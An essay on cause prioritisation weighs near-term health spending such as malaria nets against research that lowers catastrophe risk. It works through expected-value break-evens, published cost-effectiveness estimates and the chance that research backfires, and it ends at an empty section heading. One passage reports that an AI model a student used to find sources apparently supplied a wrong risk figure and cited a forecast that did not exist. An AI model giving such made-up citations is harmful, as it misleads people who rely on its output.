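# Comparing safety research with near-term welfare when the probabilities are uncertain

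## The choice and the expected-value rule

Cause prioritisation is the study of how to divide limited money among different ways of doing good. A standing problem in the field is how to compare a nearly sure benefit soon, such as lives saved through public health, with research that might reduce the chance of a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or a disaster involving advanced artificial intelligence. Evaluators can use trials and death records to assess the health programme. They have much less evidence about the research, because a catastrophe on that scale has never happened and nothing visible happens if the research works. The comparison therefore depends on probabilities that people have to judge rather than measure, and much of the disagreement is about how far a donor should act on such judgements.

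In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney illustrates the choice with a philanthropic organisation that has $1 million to grant. It can fund public health programmes in the developing world (N, the near-term option) or research into pandemic risks from novel pathogens (L, the research option).

### The rule and the case for it

The usual advice to a donor who wants to do the most good is to pick the option with the highest expected value. An option's expected value is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A probability here is a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the donor's evidence supports the claim that something will happen. It need not be a frequency in past data, so a donor can also assign probabilities to unprecedented events, which have no such data.

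Carlsmith and Balasubramanian, in *Expected Utility Maximization*, illustrate the rule with two charities. One would save a single patient for certain. The other would spend the same sum giving an old drug to 1,000 people, with a 1% chance of saving them all and a 99% chance of saving no one. The drug's expected value is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives, compared with 1 for the certain treatment, so the rule favours the drug even though it will almost certainly save no one.

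One argument for accepting this appeals to what the people affected would want. Suppose all 1,001 patients had to choose a policy before learning who was the single patient and who was among the 1,000. The certain treatment gives each of them about a 0.1% chance of rescue and the drug gives each about 1%, so everyone would choose the drug.

A more familiar defence of the rule is based on long-run results. A foundation that faced a thousand independent choices of this kind would save 1,000 lives by always funding the certain treatment and about 10,000 by always funding the drug. This defence applies poorly to catastrophe research because there is only one world, and grants aimed at the same catastrophe do not succeed or fail independently, so a donor cannot count on wins and losses averaging out. The argument from what everyone would want supports the rule better here because it does not depend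 on repeated choices.

Payoffs also need a common unit. Lives saved is adequate for most purposes, but health economists often prefer the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health. Tarsney uses QALYs for N. He starts with a 2021 figure from GiveWell, a charity evaluator, of about $3,000 per life saved by vitamin A supplements. Counting each life as 30 QALYs, he gets 10,000 QALYs for $1 million.

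The expected-value sum should use the marginal effect of the extra $1 million, which is the difference it makes given what everyone else already spends. Donors easily confuse this with a field's average record, but the two can differ greatly. By the estimates in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021), NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which tracked most of the large asteroids near Earth, provided more than a thousand times as much protection per dollar as a search for the remaining ones would now.

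Tarsney states that the expected-value rule requires a precise probability for every possibility that matters, and he combines the rule with a measure of value that adds up everyone's welfare. He adopts this combination partly because many people accept it. A critic can reject any part of it without disputing the arithmetic.

### The running example

The numbers that follow are illustrative. They are round so that the arithmetic stays easy, and they are not estimates of any real programme.

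N saves lives at $5,000 each, so $1 million saves 200. L lowers the probability of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people now alive. Write Δ for the amount by which it lowers that probability. Then:

EV(N) = 200 lives

EV(L) = Δ × 8,000,000,000 lives

The two are equal when

Δ = 200 / 8,000,000,000 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 40 million.

The break-even risk reduction equals the lives N saves divided by the lives the catastrophe would take, which here is one in 40 million. L has the higher expected value if $1 million of research lowers the probability of the catastrophe by more than this, and N does if the reduction is smaller.

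In the patients' argument, the same number, one in 40 million, is also the chance of being among the 200 whom N saves, for a person who knows only that they are one of the 8 billion. At break-even, L reduces that person's chance of dying by the same amount.

L would break even if it reduced the probability of catastrophe by one in 40 million, for example from 1% to 0.9999975%. This is equivalent to paying $400 billion for each percentage point of risk removed, assuming that each additional million dollars reduces the risk by the same amount.

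Δ is an absolute change in probability, but published claims about research don't always specify whether a change is absolute or proportional. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, an essay from the effective altruism community, includes an estimate that extra spending could reduce AI risk "by 1%", which could be read either way. If the total risk is 10%, as the essay assumes, a proportional cut of 1% is 0.1 percentage points, while an absolute cut of 1% is 1 percentage point. Δ can also be negative. For example, research on dangerous pathogens can cause the accident it is meant to prevent.

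### How the break-even moves

The answer depends on only two inputs. One is the number of future people, for which Greaves and MacAskill give three estimates: a main one of 10²⁴, a low one of 10¹⁸ and a "restricted" one of 10¹⁴. The restricted estimate assumes that humanity stays on Earth for about a million years, the typical lifespan of a mammal species, with 10 billion lives per century.

| Change to the example | Lives N saves | Lives at stake | Break-even Δ |
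|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 8 billion | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ (1 in 40 million) |
| Catastrophe kills 5 billion | 200 | 5 billion | 4 × 10⁻⁸ (1 in 25 million) |
| Catastrophe kills 800 million | 200 | 800 million | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ (1 in 4 million) |
| N is ten times better | 2,000 | 8 billion | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ (1 in 4 million) |
| Future people count, restricted figure | 200 | 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁻¹² (1 in 500 billion) |
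| Future people count, low figure | 200 | 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ (1 in 5 quadrillion) |
| Future people count, main figure | 200 | 10²⁴ | 2 × 10⁻²² (1 in 5 sextillion) |

Assuming a better health programme or a smaller catastrophe changes the threshold by a factor of about ten. Counting future people changes it by a factor of more than ten thousand even with the restricted figure, and by a factor of about a hundred trillion with the main figure.

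The three figures differ so much because an expected value tends to depend mostly on the largest scenario to which a person gives any credence. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number, while a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies the restricted figure by 100. Greaves and MacAskill include the smaller figures because they do not want their case to depend on tiny credences that people will settle the galaxy.

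Switching from lives to QALYs barely matters by comparison. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, an essay that counts only people now alive, estimates that people would lose an average of 32.5 years of life each if everyone died tomorrow. If we use Tarsney's figure of 30 QALYs for each life that N saves and ignore ill health, the break-even is 2.3 × 10⁻⁸. If N mostly saves small children, who would gain perhaps 60 years each, the break-even is about twice as high.

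### Whether the case needs future people

The base case leaves out everyone not yet born, so the argument for L can be made without counting them. This helps its defenders, because many people deny that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Shulman and Thornley avoid that premise in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They apply the cost-benefit test that US agencies use for safety rules, define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and conclude that the US government should spend far more on prevention even if only people alive today matter. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) also uses an economic model to find that, in most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk is worthwhile even if later generations are given no value.

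These results support the claim that a rich country underspends on its own citizens' safety, but they do less to show that a donor should choose L over N. Shulman and Thornley value an American life at $7 million at the lowest, and Jones uses $10 million. At those values, research that saved lives at an expected cost of $1 million each would be well worth funding, but N would still save 200 times as many people per dollar. To beat N on present lives alone, L has to save more than 1,400 times as many lives per dollar as it would need to justify its cost at $7 million a life.

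The last three rows of the table, where counting future people lowers the threshold so far, credit L with its effect on future generations but give N no such credit. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) questions this asymmetry, since people whom N saves may have children, who have children in turn. A forum summary of the 2025 version, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, covers several standard population models. In one of them, social norms fix family size, so a change in population today persists as the same proportional change for ever. Under that model, saving 200 people out of 8 billion in the running example raises the whole future population by one part in 40 million, and preventing extinction with probability Δ preserves a share Δ of it. The size of the future population cancels out, and the break-even Δ returns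 to one in 40 million.

The result depends heavily on the model. In a Malthusian model, where natural resources cap the population, it returns to the cap whatever N does, so the very low thresholds still hold. But they don't seem to follow from caring about the future alone. They also require that the lives N saves have almost no effect on the size of the later population.

The number of lives at stake also depends on the size of the catastrophe. The figures 10¹⁴ and 10²⁴ apply to extinction, or to a collapse from which humanity never recovers. If a catastrophe kills 5 billion people and the survivors rebuild, most future generations still come into existence, so those figures would overstate the loss.

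### Three kinds of uncertainty

N is only nearly certain to work, since a shipment may go astray, families may not use what they receive, or another donor might have paid anyway. If there is a 5% chance that N achieves nothing, its expected value falls from 200 lives to 190, and the break-even falls from 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ to about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. Disagreement about costs matters slightly more. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that malaria bednets cost around $4,000 per life saved, which is between Tarsney's figure and the $5,000 of the running example. The estimates of pandemic risk they cite vary far more, with the chance of an extinction-level pandemic in the next century ranging from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50.

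People call both N and L "uncertain", and on the side of L the word covers several conditions that call for different treatment.

The simplest case is risk, in which the donor knows the probabilities but not the outcome. If the donor knew that Δ was exactly one in 40 million, L would almost certainly change nothing, but its expected value would be exactly 200 lives.

Usually the donor does not know Δ. Second-order uncertainty is uncertainty about a probability, expressed as probabilities over its possible values. For example, a donor might think it 90% likely that the research is useless, so that Δ is zero, and 10% likely that Δ is one in 4 million.

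Ambiguity is the condition in which the evidence supports a range of probabilities but no single one. Tarsney assumes precise probabilities, which rules ambiguity out. Suppose the donor can defend only a range for Δ, from −10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶, and has no grounds for weighting one part of it over another. The lower bound is negative because the research might backfire. The expected value of L then lies anywhere between 80 lives lost and 8,000 saved. N's 200 falls inside that range, so the expected-value rule does not rank the two options. The donor needs a further principle, and decision theorists disagree about which one to use.

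## Estimating what each option achieves

The running example takes N's 200 lives as given and doesn't give a value for Δ. Evaluators estimate N's figure mostly by multiplying quantities that somebody has counted, but nearly every factor in an estimate for L is a guess. Published guesses about Δ differ by a factor of about 100,000.

### From trials to a cost per life

GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) works through the case of bednets, with Uganda as the example. Delivering a net costs about $4.25. Households use 63% of the nets, each net covers 1.8 people on average, and 17% of the population is under five, so getting one more young child under a net costs about $22. For a grant of $1 million the sum then runs:

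Children under nets: $1,000,000 / $22.15 ≈ 45,000

Child-years of protection, at two years per net: ≈ 89,000

Deaths expected without nets, at 0.64% a year: ≈ 570

Deaths averted, at a 51% reduction: ≈ 290

Cost per death averted: ≈ $3,400

GiveWell derives the 51% from a meta-analysis of randomised trials, in which handing out nets cut malaria cases by 45%. It converts this into an effect on deaths per year of protection and adjusts it for mosquitoes' resistance to the insecticide, among other things.

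The death rate is less certain. Records of causes of death are unreliable in the countries concerned, so GiveWell uses modelled estimates. It then assumes that for every death attributed to malaria, malaria contributes to another 0.75 deaths attributed to other causes. GiveWell calls this a highly uncertain guess. If it assumed no indirect deaths, its final cost per life saved in Uganda would rise by three quarters.

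That final cost is about $5,000 rather than $3,400, mostly because another funder might pay for a campaign if GiveWell did not. GiveWell puts the chance of this at 20% to 60%, depending on the place, and cuts its estimate of the benefit in Uganda by 32%. That cut alone would raise the cost from $3,400 to $5,000.

The newest figures are similar. In May 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant so far, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. According to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), the grant should avert 67,000 deaths at about $4,100 each, or 243 lives per $1 million. The money pays for 92 million nets, but GiveWell counts only 46 million as additional, mainly because the Global Fund, the world's largest malaria funder, would have bought and delivered some nets anyway and will now put that money into delivery.

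Other programmes fall in the same range. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* lists average costs per life saved for 2022 to 2024: $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash incentives to vaccinate infants and $5,500 for nets. At those costs, the break-even Δ would be between 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ and 3.6 × 10⁻⁸. The running example's $5,000 is therefore a reasonable round number, and better data on N would hardly change the comparison.

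### The same exercise for research

Nobody has run a trial of catastrophe research, so an estimate of Δ has to come from a chain of separate judgements:

Δ = P × R × M × U

P is the probability of the catastrophe without the research. R is the share of that probability that the research could remove if donors fully funded it. M is the share of that reduction that the extra $1 million buys. U is the probability that the people who could act on the results do so.

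Suppose in the running example that P is 1%, that a full research programme would remove a fifth of it, that the programme costs $10 billion, so that $1 million buys one ten-thousandth, and that there is a one in four chance that governments or companies use the results. Then:

Δ = 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.0001 × 0.25 = 5 × 10⁻⁸

This is one in 20 million, and L's expected value is 400 lives, twice that of N. Halving any one of the four factors gives the two options the same expected value.

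Errors in the four factors multiply. If all four are three times too high, the true value of L is about 5 lives, and if all four are three times too low, it is about 32,000. The errors probably aren't independent, because someone who is hopeful about what research can discover is likely to be hopeful about whether anyone will use it. If they were independent, they would partly cancel, but the typical combined error would still be a factor of about nine, giving a range from 44 to 3,600 lives.

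Forecasts provide some outside evidence about P, at least for AI, though they don't settle much. Hazem (2026) collects several in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* In a forecasting tournament reported by Karger and colleagues (2023), superforecasters (people with strong records on real-world prediction questions) put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and domain experts put it at 3%. The median answer in a survey of 2,778 AI researchers was 5%. Hazem found no measurements of the effect of research.

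M is easy to get wrong even on its own terms. One ten-thousandth of the money buys one ten-thousandth of the effect only if every million does equal work, and in most fields the early work achieves more. A common alternative assumes that each doubling of total effort removes a fixed share of the risk. If that share is f, and the field has already spent S, a small extra sum m gives

Δ ≈ P × f × (m / S) / ln 2

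With P at 1% and f at 5%, an extra $1 million gives a Δ of 7 × 10⁻⁷ when the field has spent $1 billion and 7 × 10⁻⁹ when it has spent $100 billion. L stops beating N once the field has spent about $29 billion. So two donors who agree about the danger and about how well research works can still disagree about Δ, because they are thinking of different fields or of the same field at times ten years apart.

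### Microdooms

Some people who work on existential risk count in microdooms because numbers like 5 × 10⁻⁸ are hard to think about. A microdoom is a reduction of one in a million in the probability of existential catastrophe. In the running example, a microdoom is worth 8,000 expected lives, and saving that many through N would cost $40 million. The break-even Δ is a fortieth of a microdoom.

The microdoom, a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, was first used to estimate the value of one more person working on AI safety. The simplest model assumes that growing the field from 350 people to 10,000 would cut the probability of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, with each new person contributing equally. Each would then reduce the probability by 0.1 / 9,650, or about 10 microdooms. A model with diminishing returns and a maximum possible cut of 20 percentage points gives 49 microdooms for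 one more person.

These estimates are for careers rather than grants, so converting them to a figure per dollar requires assuming what a career costs. If salary and overheads over a working life total $5 million, the estimates come to 2 to 10 microdooms per $1 million, or 80 to 400 times the break-even.

The arithmetic is sound, but the modeller chooses the total effect, a reduction in risk of 10 or 20 percentage points, and the rest of the model mostly divides it among researchers. A reader who thinks the total risk is 1% can't accept either figure, because research can't remove more risk than exists.

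### What published estimates imply

Few published estimates quote Δ per $1 million, but most contain a cost and an effect from which it follows.

The best-known estimate comes from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's work on biosecurity, in which $250 billion of spending reduces the risk by 1% in relative terms. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* combines this with a 3% chance of existential catastrophe from biological causes this century, which gives an absolute reduction of 0.03 percentage points, a cost of $104,167 per life saved, and a Δ of 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ per $1 million. On these numbers, N is about 20 times better.

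The essay then lowers its estimate to $1,000 per life, as a rough best guess, because Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their figure conservative and the same work would also prevent smaller pandemics. Both reasons are fair, but neither establishes how large the correction should be. This adjustment alone takes L from a twentieth as good as N to five times as good.

*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* borrows the same 1% proportional cut and assumes a starting risk of 1% and a cost of $1 billion a year for a century. This gives a risk reduction of 10⁻⁹ per $1 million spent. The two figures are close, but they share their main assumption, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

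Other estimates are more favourable to research. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has used a round figure of $100 billion for one percentage point of risk reduction, which makes Δ 10⁻⁷. *Prioritizing x-risks* cites an older 80,000 Hours estimate that an extra $100 million a year would cut AI risk by 1%, which could mean 1% of the existing risk or one percentage point. If the spending lasts 30 years, Δ is 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ on the proportional reading and 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ on the absolute one.

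Jones's estimate is at the other extreme. The baseline in the January 2025 draft of his paper has the same structure as the first three links of the chain. It assumes that the risk of extinction from AI is 1%, that spending could remove up to half of that risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. A year's GDP would therefore reduce the risk by 0.25 percentage points. US GDP is roughly $29 trillion, so Δ is about 9 × 10⁻¹¹. Jones does not present these inputs as findings. He varies the initial risk from 0% to 2% and the effectiveness of a year's GDP from 0% to 99%, and his case for heavy spending relies on the high value he sets on each life.

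| Estimate | Cost and effect | Δ per $1 million | Expected lives, out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, baseline | $29 trillion for 0.25 points | 9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.7 |
| *The person-affecting value* | $100 billion for 0.01 points | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, with a 3% risk | $250 billion for 0.03 points | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 10 |
| Break-even with N | | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 200 |
| Todd | $100 billion for 1 point | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 800 |
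| 80,000 Hours on AI, proportional reading | $3 billion for 0.1 points | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,700 |
| Microdoom models, at $5 million a career | 10 to 49 microdooms per career | 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 16,000 to 80,000 |

The values in the table span about five orders of magnitude, and the break-even is near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, so a donor can't tell from the literature whether L beats N.

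The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. They concern different catastrophes, and Jones averages over trillions of dollars while the microdoom models add one person to a small field. But in Jones's formula, the first dollar achieves only about 1.4 times as much as the average dollar of that first year's GDP. Most of the gap between his estimate and those of the microdoom models comes from different assumptions about how large the risk is and how easily people can remove it.

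### A calculation with a wrong input

In April 2026, Hazem, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, did a calculation to decide whether to work on AI safety or to earn money and donate it to GiveWell's charities. He published every input and tried to make each one modest.

He started from a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe, which he attributed to Samotsvety, a forecasting group, and assumed that each doubling of research effort would remove 5% of the risk. He expected to have 3.6 working years before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most human work). Adjusted for his inexperience, these counted as 1.7 researcher-years, compared with about 15,000 for the whole field. He also assumed a 30% chance that nobody equally good would otherwise have taken the job. His estimate of the number of people at stake was about 90 billion, including future generations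 weighted by their chance of existing.

Hazem estimated that the career was equal to $13.6 million in donations, at $4,000 per life saved. He also discounted donations, because a child saved today might die in an AI catastrophe, or might have survived anyway in a world where AI had ended poverty. After that discount, a donor would have to give about $5.1 million a year to match the career.

At $4,000 per life, a career worth $13.6 million in donations is equivalent to saving 3,400 lives. Dividing by the 90 billion lives at stake implies that the career lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 3.8 × 10⁻⁸. Hazem gives no cost for employing the researcher. If that cost were $1 million for the 3.6 years, Δ would be about one and a half times the break-even. Only 8 billion of the 90 billion people are alive now, and for them alone the career is worth about $1.2 million in donations. The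 rest of the $13.6 million comes from future generations, whom readers may or may not want to count.

In May a member of Samotsvety pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%, not 0.75%, and that a Samotsvety forecast from January 2026, which Hazem had also cited, did not exist. Hazem conceded both errors. He did not know where the 0.75% had come from, but he had used an AI model to find sources and thought he had probably not checked that number. He said other figures were probably wrong too, and that he now endorsed the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

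The correction strengthens the case for research because the result scales with the risk. With 25%, the donations needed to match the career rise from $5.1 million a year to something like $170 million, and Δ goes from roughly level with N to about 50 times better. The error should still worry a donor, because the wrong figure stood for almost six weeks while readers praised the analysis, and nothing else in the calculation conflicted with it. By contrast, somebody would notice a 33-fold overestimate of Uganda's malaria death rate, because it would imply that a fifth of young children die of malaria every year.

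Readers noticed that the calculation left out the possibility of harm. Michael Dickens, who writes about cause prioritisation, replied that much past safety research had probably made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding writer on AI risk, thought the whole difficulty was making the research do more good than harm. Hazem suggested a 90% chance that doubling the field cuts the risk by a tenth and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by a tenth, which would lower the expected benefit by only a fifth. With even odds, the expected benefit would fall to zero, and donors have no measurement to show which odds are closer to the truth. The research group Rethink Priorities includes a chance of harm in its model.

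### Why AI safety has no GiveWell

Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked whether anyone published cost-effectiveness figures for AI safety charities. He gave an example, meant only to show the format, in which $10 million to some organisation would reduce extinction risk by 0.01% to 0.1%. Taken as absolute reductions, these imply a Δ of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ per $1 million, which is at or above the top of the table. This suggests that people have little sense of what size is realistic.

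Dickens answered that there was no such evaluator. He said nobody could produce figures nearly as rigorous as GiveWell's, and rough estimates would depend on invented inputs that readers would dispute. He corrected himself when others reminded him that the forecaster Nuño Sempere had built some models in 2021, but he still thought people should produce more of these estimates.

Claire Zabel, who had worked at GiveWell and then on AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, stressed that one study of the kind GiveWell relies on took eight years from start to publication, while a line of AI safety research can go in and out of fashion in a few years. She also thought that few small donors would act on the results.

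Public cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety are lacking partly because they are hard to produce and partly for social reasons. Austin Chen of Manifund, a funding platform, noted that the field is small and close-knit, so opinions travel by word of mouth and anyone who publishes a critical review must be able to handle criticism in return. Large funders have little reason to publish their analyses when they can show them privately to their own donors. Longview Philanthropy, which advises people giving more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, does use cost-effectiveness estimates.

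In April 2026 Chen reported that he and Marcus Abramovitch had since published a cost-effectiveness analysis of YouTube channels about AI safety. Manifund had nothing similar planned, but he said another project, grantmaking.ai, was looking for people to do this kind of work at scale. A YouTube channel is easier to evaluate than a research agenda because evaluators can at least count the audience, but they still have to guess how much an extra viewer changes the probability of catastrophe.

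Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, proposed a more limited goal. An evaluator could state a set of assumptions and estimate what an extra million dollars would achieve if they were true. Donors with different views about P or R could use the estimate whose assumptions match their own. This seems the most workable suggestion in the discussion, although it leaves the choice between worldviews to the donor.

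### Measured results and judgement

GiveWell's estimates also involve a lot of judgement. Its ranges for individual inputs reflect how unsure its staff feel. To compare deaths with income, it uses moral weights that count preventing the death of a child under five as worth 116 times as much as doubling one person's consumption for a year. GiveWell (2025) describes its way of setting those weights as unsatisfactory. A comparison in lives alone doesn't need the weights, but it still depends on the guess about what other funders would have done.

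The difference is that people can check much of the calculation for N against observed results. Before making the Congo grant, GiveWell checked whether earlier campaigns there had worked. According to GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*, provinces receive nets at different times, so its staff compared neighbouring households on opposite sides of a provincial border where only one side had recently had a campaign. Child deaths were lower where the nets had arrived. In its review of a 2023 grant in the country, GiveWell put the reduction in the risk of child death at about 25%, which made the grant roughly as cost-effective as predicted. GiveWell made these assessments of its own grants itself, but it has hired an outside researcher to repeat the border analysis and plans to submit it for peer review.

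According to GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better Webinar Transcript* (2026), one such review showed that early grants for vaccination incentives in Nigeria were about twice as cost-effective as forecast. Another led GiveWell not to renew a grant for water chlorination.

A funder of catastrophe research can't do this for Δ. If P is 1%, the century will probably pass safely whether or not the research helps. The funder can check U by looking at whether governments or companies adopted the results, and this is worth doing because the research has no benefit unless it is adopted. But adoption gives little information about how much danger the adopted measures removed.

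The remaining uncertainty is therefore much larger for research than for the Congo grant. The middle half of GiveWell's estimated outcomes for the grant runs from 5.4 to 20.8 times its benchmark, a factor of about four, while the estimates in the research table span a factor of 100,000. The two ranges are not strictly comparable, because the first reflects one organisation's uncertainty and the second collects different people's best guesses, but no adjustment for that would bring them close.

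Both sides also tend to quote average effects, but the donor needs to know the effect of the next dollar. In 2025, GiveWell generally considered grants that it expected to do at least 8 times as much good as its benchmark, and the average across its grants was 16 times. If an extra $1 million funds programmes near the threshold, N does about half as much good per dollar as GiveWell's average grant. In the running example, N would then save 100 lives, and the break-even would fall to 1.25 × 10⁻⁸.

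For research, the gap between average and marginal impact can be much wider. If the 350 people in the original microdoom models had together already cut the risk by 10 percentage points, their average would be 286 microdooms each, compared with 10 for a newcomer under the straight-line model. In the same calculation, a tenth of the people have nine tenths of the impact and the median is 31, so few people are close to the average.

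## What changes when the probability is itself uncertain

Published estimates of Δ span a factor of 100,000, so a donor can't reasonably treat any one of them as known; the alternative is to give some credence to several. Under the expected-value rule, only the average value of Δ affects how L ranks against N, so spreading credence this way changes less than one might expect. Most of the difficulty is in arriving at a credible average.

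### Averaging over the possible values

Suppose the donor thinks Δ is 10⁻⁶ with probability 0.1, 10⁻⁸ with probability 0.3 and zero with probability 0.6. In those cases L saves 8,000, 80 or 0 lives in expectation, so

EV(L) = (0.1 × 8,000) + (0.3 × 80) + (0.6 × 0) = 824 lives

L beats N's 200 by a factor of four, even though there is a 90% chance that N is the better option.

The mean of Δ is 1.03 × 10⁻⁷, and multiplying it by 8 billion gives the same 824. A donor who cares only about outcomes should therefore act as if they knew that Δ was 1.03 × 10⁻⁷, because the overall chance that L prevents the catastrophe is the same in both cases.

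The shortcut works because the number of lives L saves is proportional to Δ. It fails for quantities that affect the total nonlinearly, such as the yearly risk that something interrupts the research. The shortcut also requires a weight for each possible value, which some donors will say they can't supply.

The median and the most likely value of Δ are both zero here. A donor who used the most likely value as a best guess would conclude that L saves nobody and would fund N. Zero accurately describes what will probably happen, but it leaves out how large the unlikely success would be.

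Of the 824 lives, 800 come from the 10% chance that Δ is 10⁻⁶. If the donor moved probability from Δ = 10⁻⁶ to Δ = 0, L would stay ahead of N until the chance of 10⁻⁶ fell to 2.2%. Two donors who disagree about L should therefore discuss whether that chance is nearer 10% or 1%, because the most probable result of the research hardly affects the comparison.

Averaging the published estimates has a similar result. If a donor gave equal weight to the six estimates in the earlier table, using the lower microdoom figure, the mean Δ would be about 4 × 10⁻⁷, or 3,200 lives. The microdoom models would account for 82% of that mean. Without them, the mean falls to about 690 lives, which still exceeds N. But equal weights are arbitrary, and none of the six estimates includes a chance that the research does harm.

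### When research might do harm

Now suppose the donor moves 0.1 of the probability from Δ = 0 to Δ = −10⁻⁶, meaning that the research makes the catastrophe more likely. The expected value becomes 800 − 800 + 24 = 24 lives, and N is eight times better, even though the donor's probability of a large success hasn't changed. A 7.8% chance of an equally large backfire is enough to make the expected value of L equal to that of N.

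Raising the stakes doesn't increase the expected number of lives saved if the potential harm grows as much as the potential benefit. If the two large values were 10⁻⁴ and −10⁻⁴, L would still save 24 lives in expectation. The sign of Δ therefore deserves as much effort as its size, but most published estimates deal only with the size.

Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, describes how her group at Rethink Priorities handles this. They split Δ into the chance that a project has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, and the sizes of the good and bad effects. In one scenario, her colleague Laura Duffy assumes a 20% chance of any effect and a 55% chance that an effect is good. If a good effect in the running example is worth 10⁻⁶ and a bad one costs h, then

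Δ = 0.2 × (0.55 × 10⁻⁶ − 0.45 × h)

L saves 880 lives if bad effects are negligible and 520 if they are half as large as good ones. If the two are equally large, L saves 160, fewer than N. The result therefore depends a good deal on Duffy's assumption in this scenario that bad effects are smaller than good ones.

According to Clatterbuck, people who study existential risk typically estimate in surveys that an effective project would remove between 0.1 and 10 basis points of risk per $1 billion. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so this is a Δ of 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ per $1 million. The ends of that range are the two non-zero values in the donor's beliefs above. Duffy counted only the next 120 to 180 years and found that projects removing less than about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion were roughly as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. Even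 under her most favourable assumptions, research was only about a hundred times more cost-effective than bednets.

Clatterbuck concludes that a project with a very large expected effect can still be worthwhile despite a fair chance of backfiring, but that this chance is extremely important for more modest projects. This is right as long as a good effect is more likely than a bad one. If the odds are 55 to 45 in favour of a good effect, and the good and bad effects would be equally large, L needs a good effect of at least 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ to beat N.

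Safety research could backfire by making AI easier to sell, as Dickens feared, or by giving false reassurance. If a safety test misses a danger, a company might release a system it would otherwise have held back. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses might also publish something that helps an attacker.

Some projects carry much less of this risk than others. Clatterbuck ranks several kinds of biosecurity project, though she labels the ranking as speculation. Protective equipment and air filtration rank high, because they are useful against ordinary diseases and it is hard to see how they could cause an extinction-level pandemic. Technology for producing vaccines quickly is in the middle, since it might also make viruses easier to engineer. Hunting for dangerous viruses or creating them in a laboratory has perhaps the largest potential benefit and the largest potential harm. She suggests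 that effects are easier to predict when a project makes a small change to a system people already understand, such as giving masks to a hospital, than when it alters how governments or rival powers behave.

The same features that give a project high leverage often make its effects hard to predict. It helps to estimate separately whether a project will do good or harm and how large its effect will be, because most of the evidence donors can collect, such as how many companies adopt a technique, is only about size.

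### Multiplying uncertain factors

The earlier estimate of Δ, which gave L 400 lives, came from multiplying one number for each of four factors. They included the share of the risk that research could remove (R) and the chance that anyone uses the results (U). Even if each number is the correct average for its own factor, their product is the correct average for Δ only if the factors are independent. For two of them,

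mean of (R × U) = (mean of R) × (mean of U) + covariance of R and U

The covariance is positive if R and U tend to be high together, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low.

Suppose R is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.35, and U is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.45, so their means are still 0.2 and 0.25. If they are independent, L saves 400 lives as before. If they are always both high or both low, the mean of their product rises from 0.05 to 0.08 and L saves 640 lives. If one is high whenever the other is low, the mean falls to 0.02 and L saves 160 lives, which is fewer than N. The donor's best guess about each factor is the same in all three cases.

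A correlation in either direction is plausible. A government that takes the danger seriously might both give researchers the access they need and act on their results, which would make R and U rise together. But the measures that would remove the most risk may be expensive, such as halting a profitable technology, and so the least likely to be adopted. P and R might also move in opposite directions. If advanced AI is very hard to control, the risk is high and research can do less to reduce it.

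A separate problem is that people's best guesses are usually middle values rather than averages. Suppose the true value of each of the four factors is equally likely to be three times the guess or a third of it. Each factor's mean is then 1.67 times the guess. If the errors are independent, the mean of Δ is 7.7 times the product of the guesses, and L saves about 3,100 lives on average. If all four errors go in the same direction, L saves either 5 lives or 32,000, with a mean of about 16,000.

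So the less a donor knows about the factors, the better L looks. The arithmetic is correct, because a donor who thinks L is equally likely to save 5 or 32,000 lives should expect it to save about 16,000. But the donor has reason to ask where the spread comes from. A wide range of estimates may only reflect how badly people estimate, in which case the top of the range is no evidence that research that good exists.

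### The optimizer's curse

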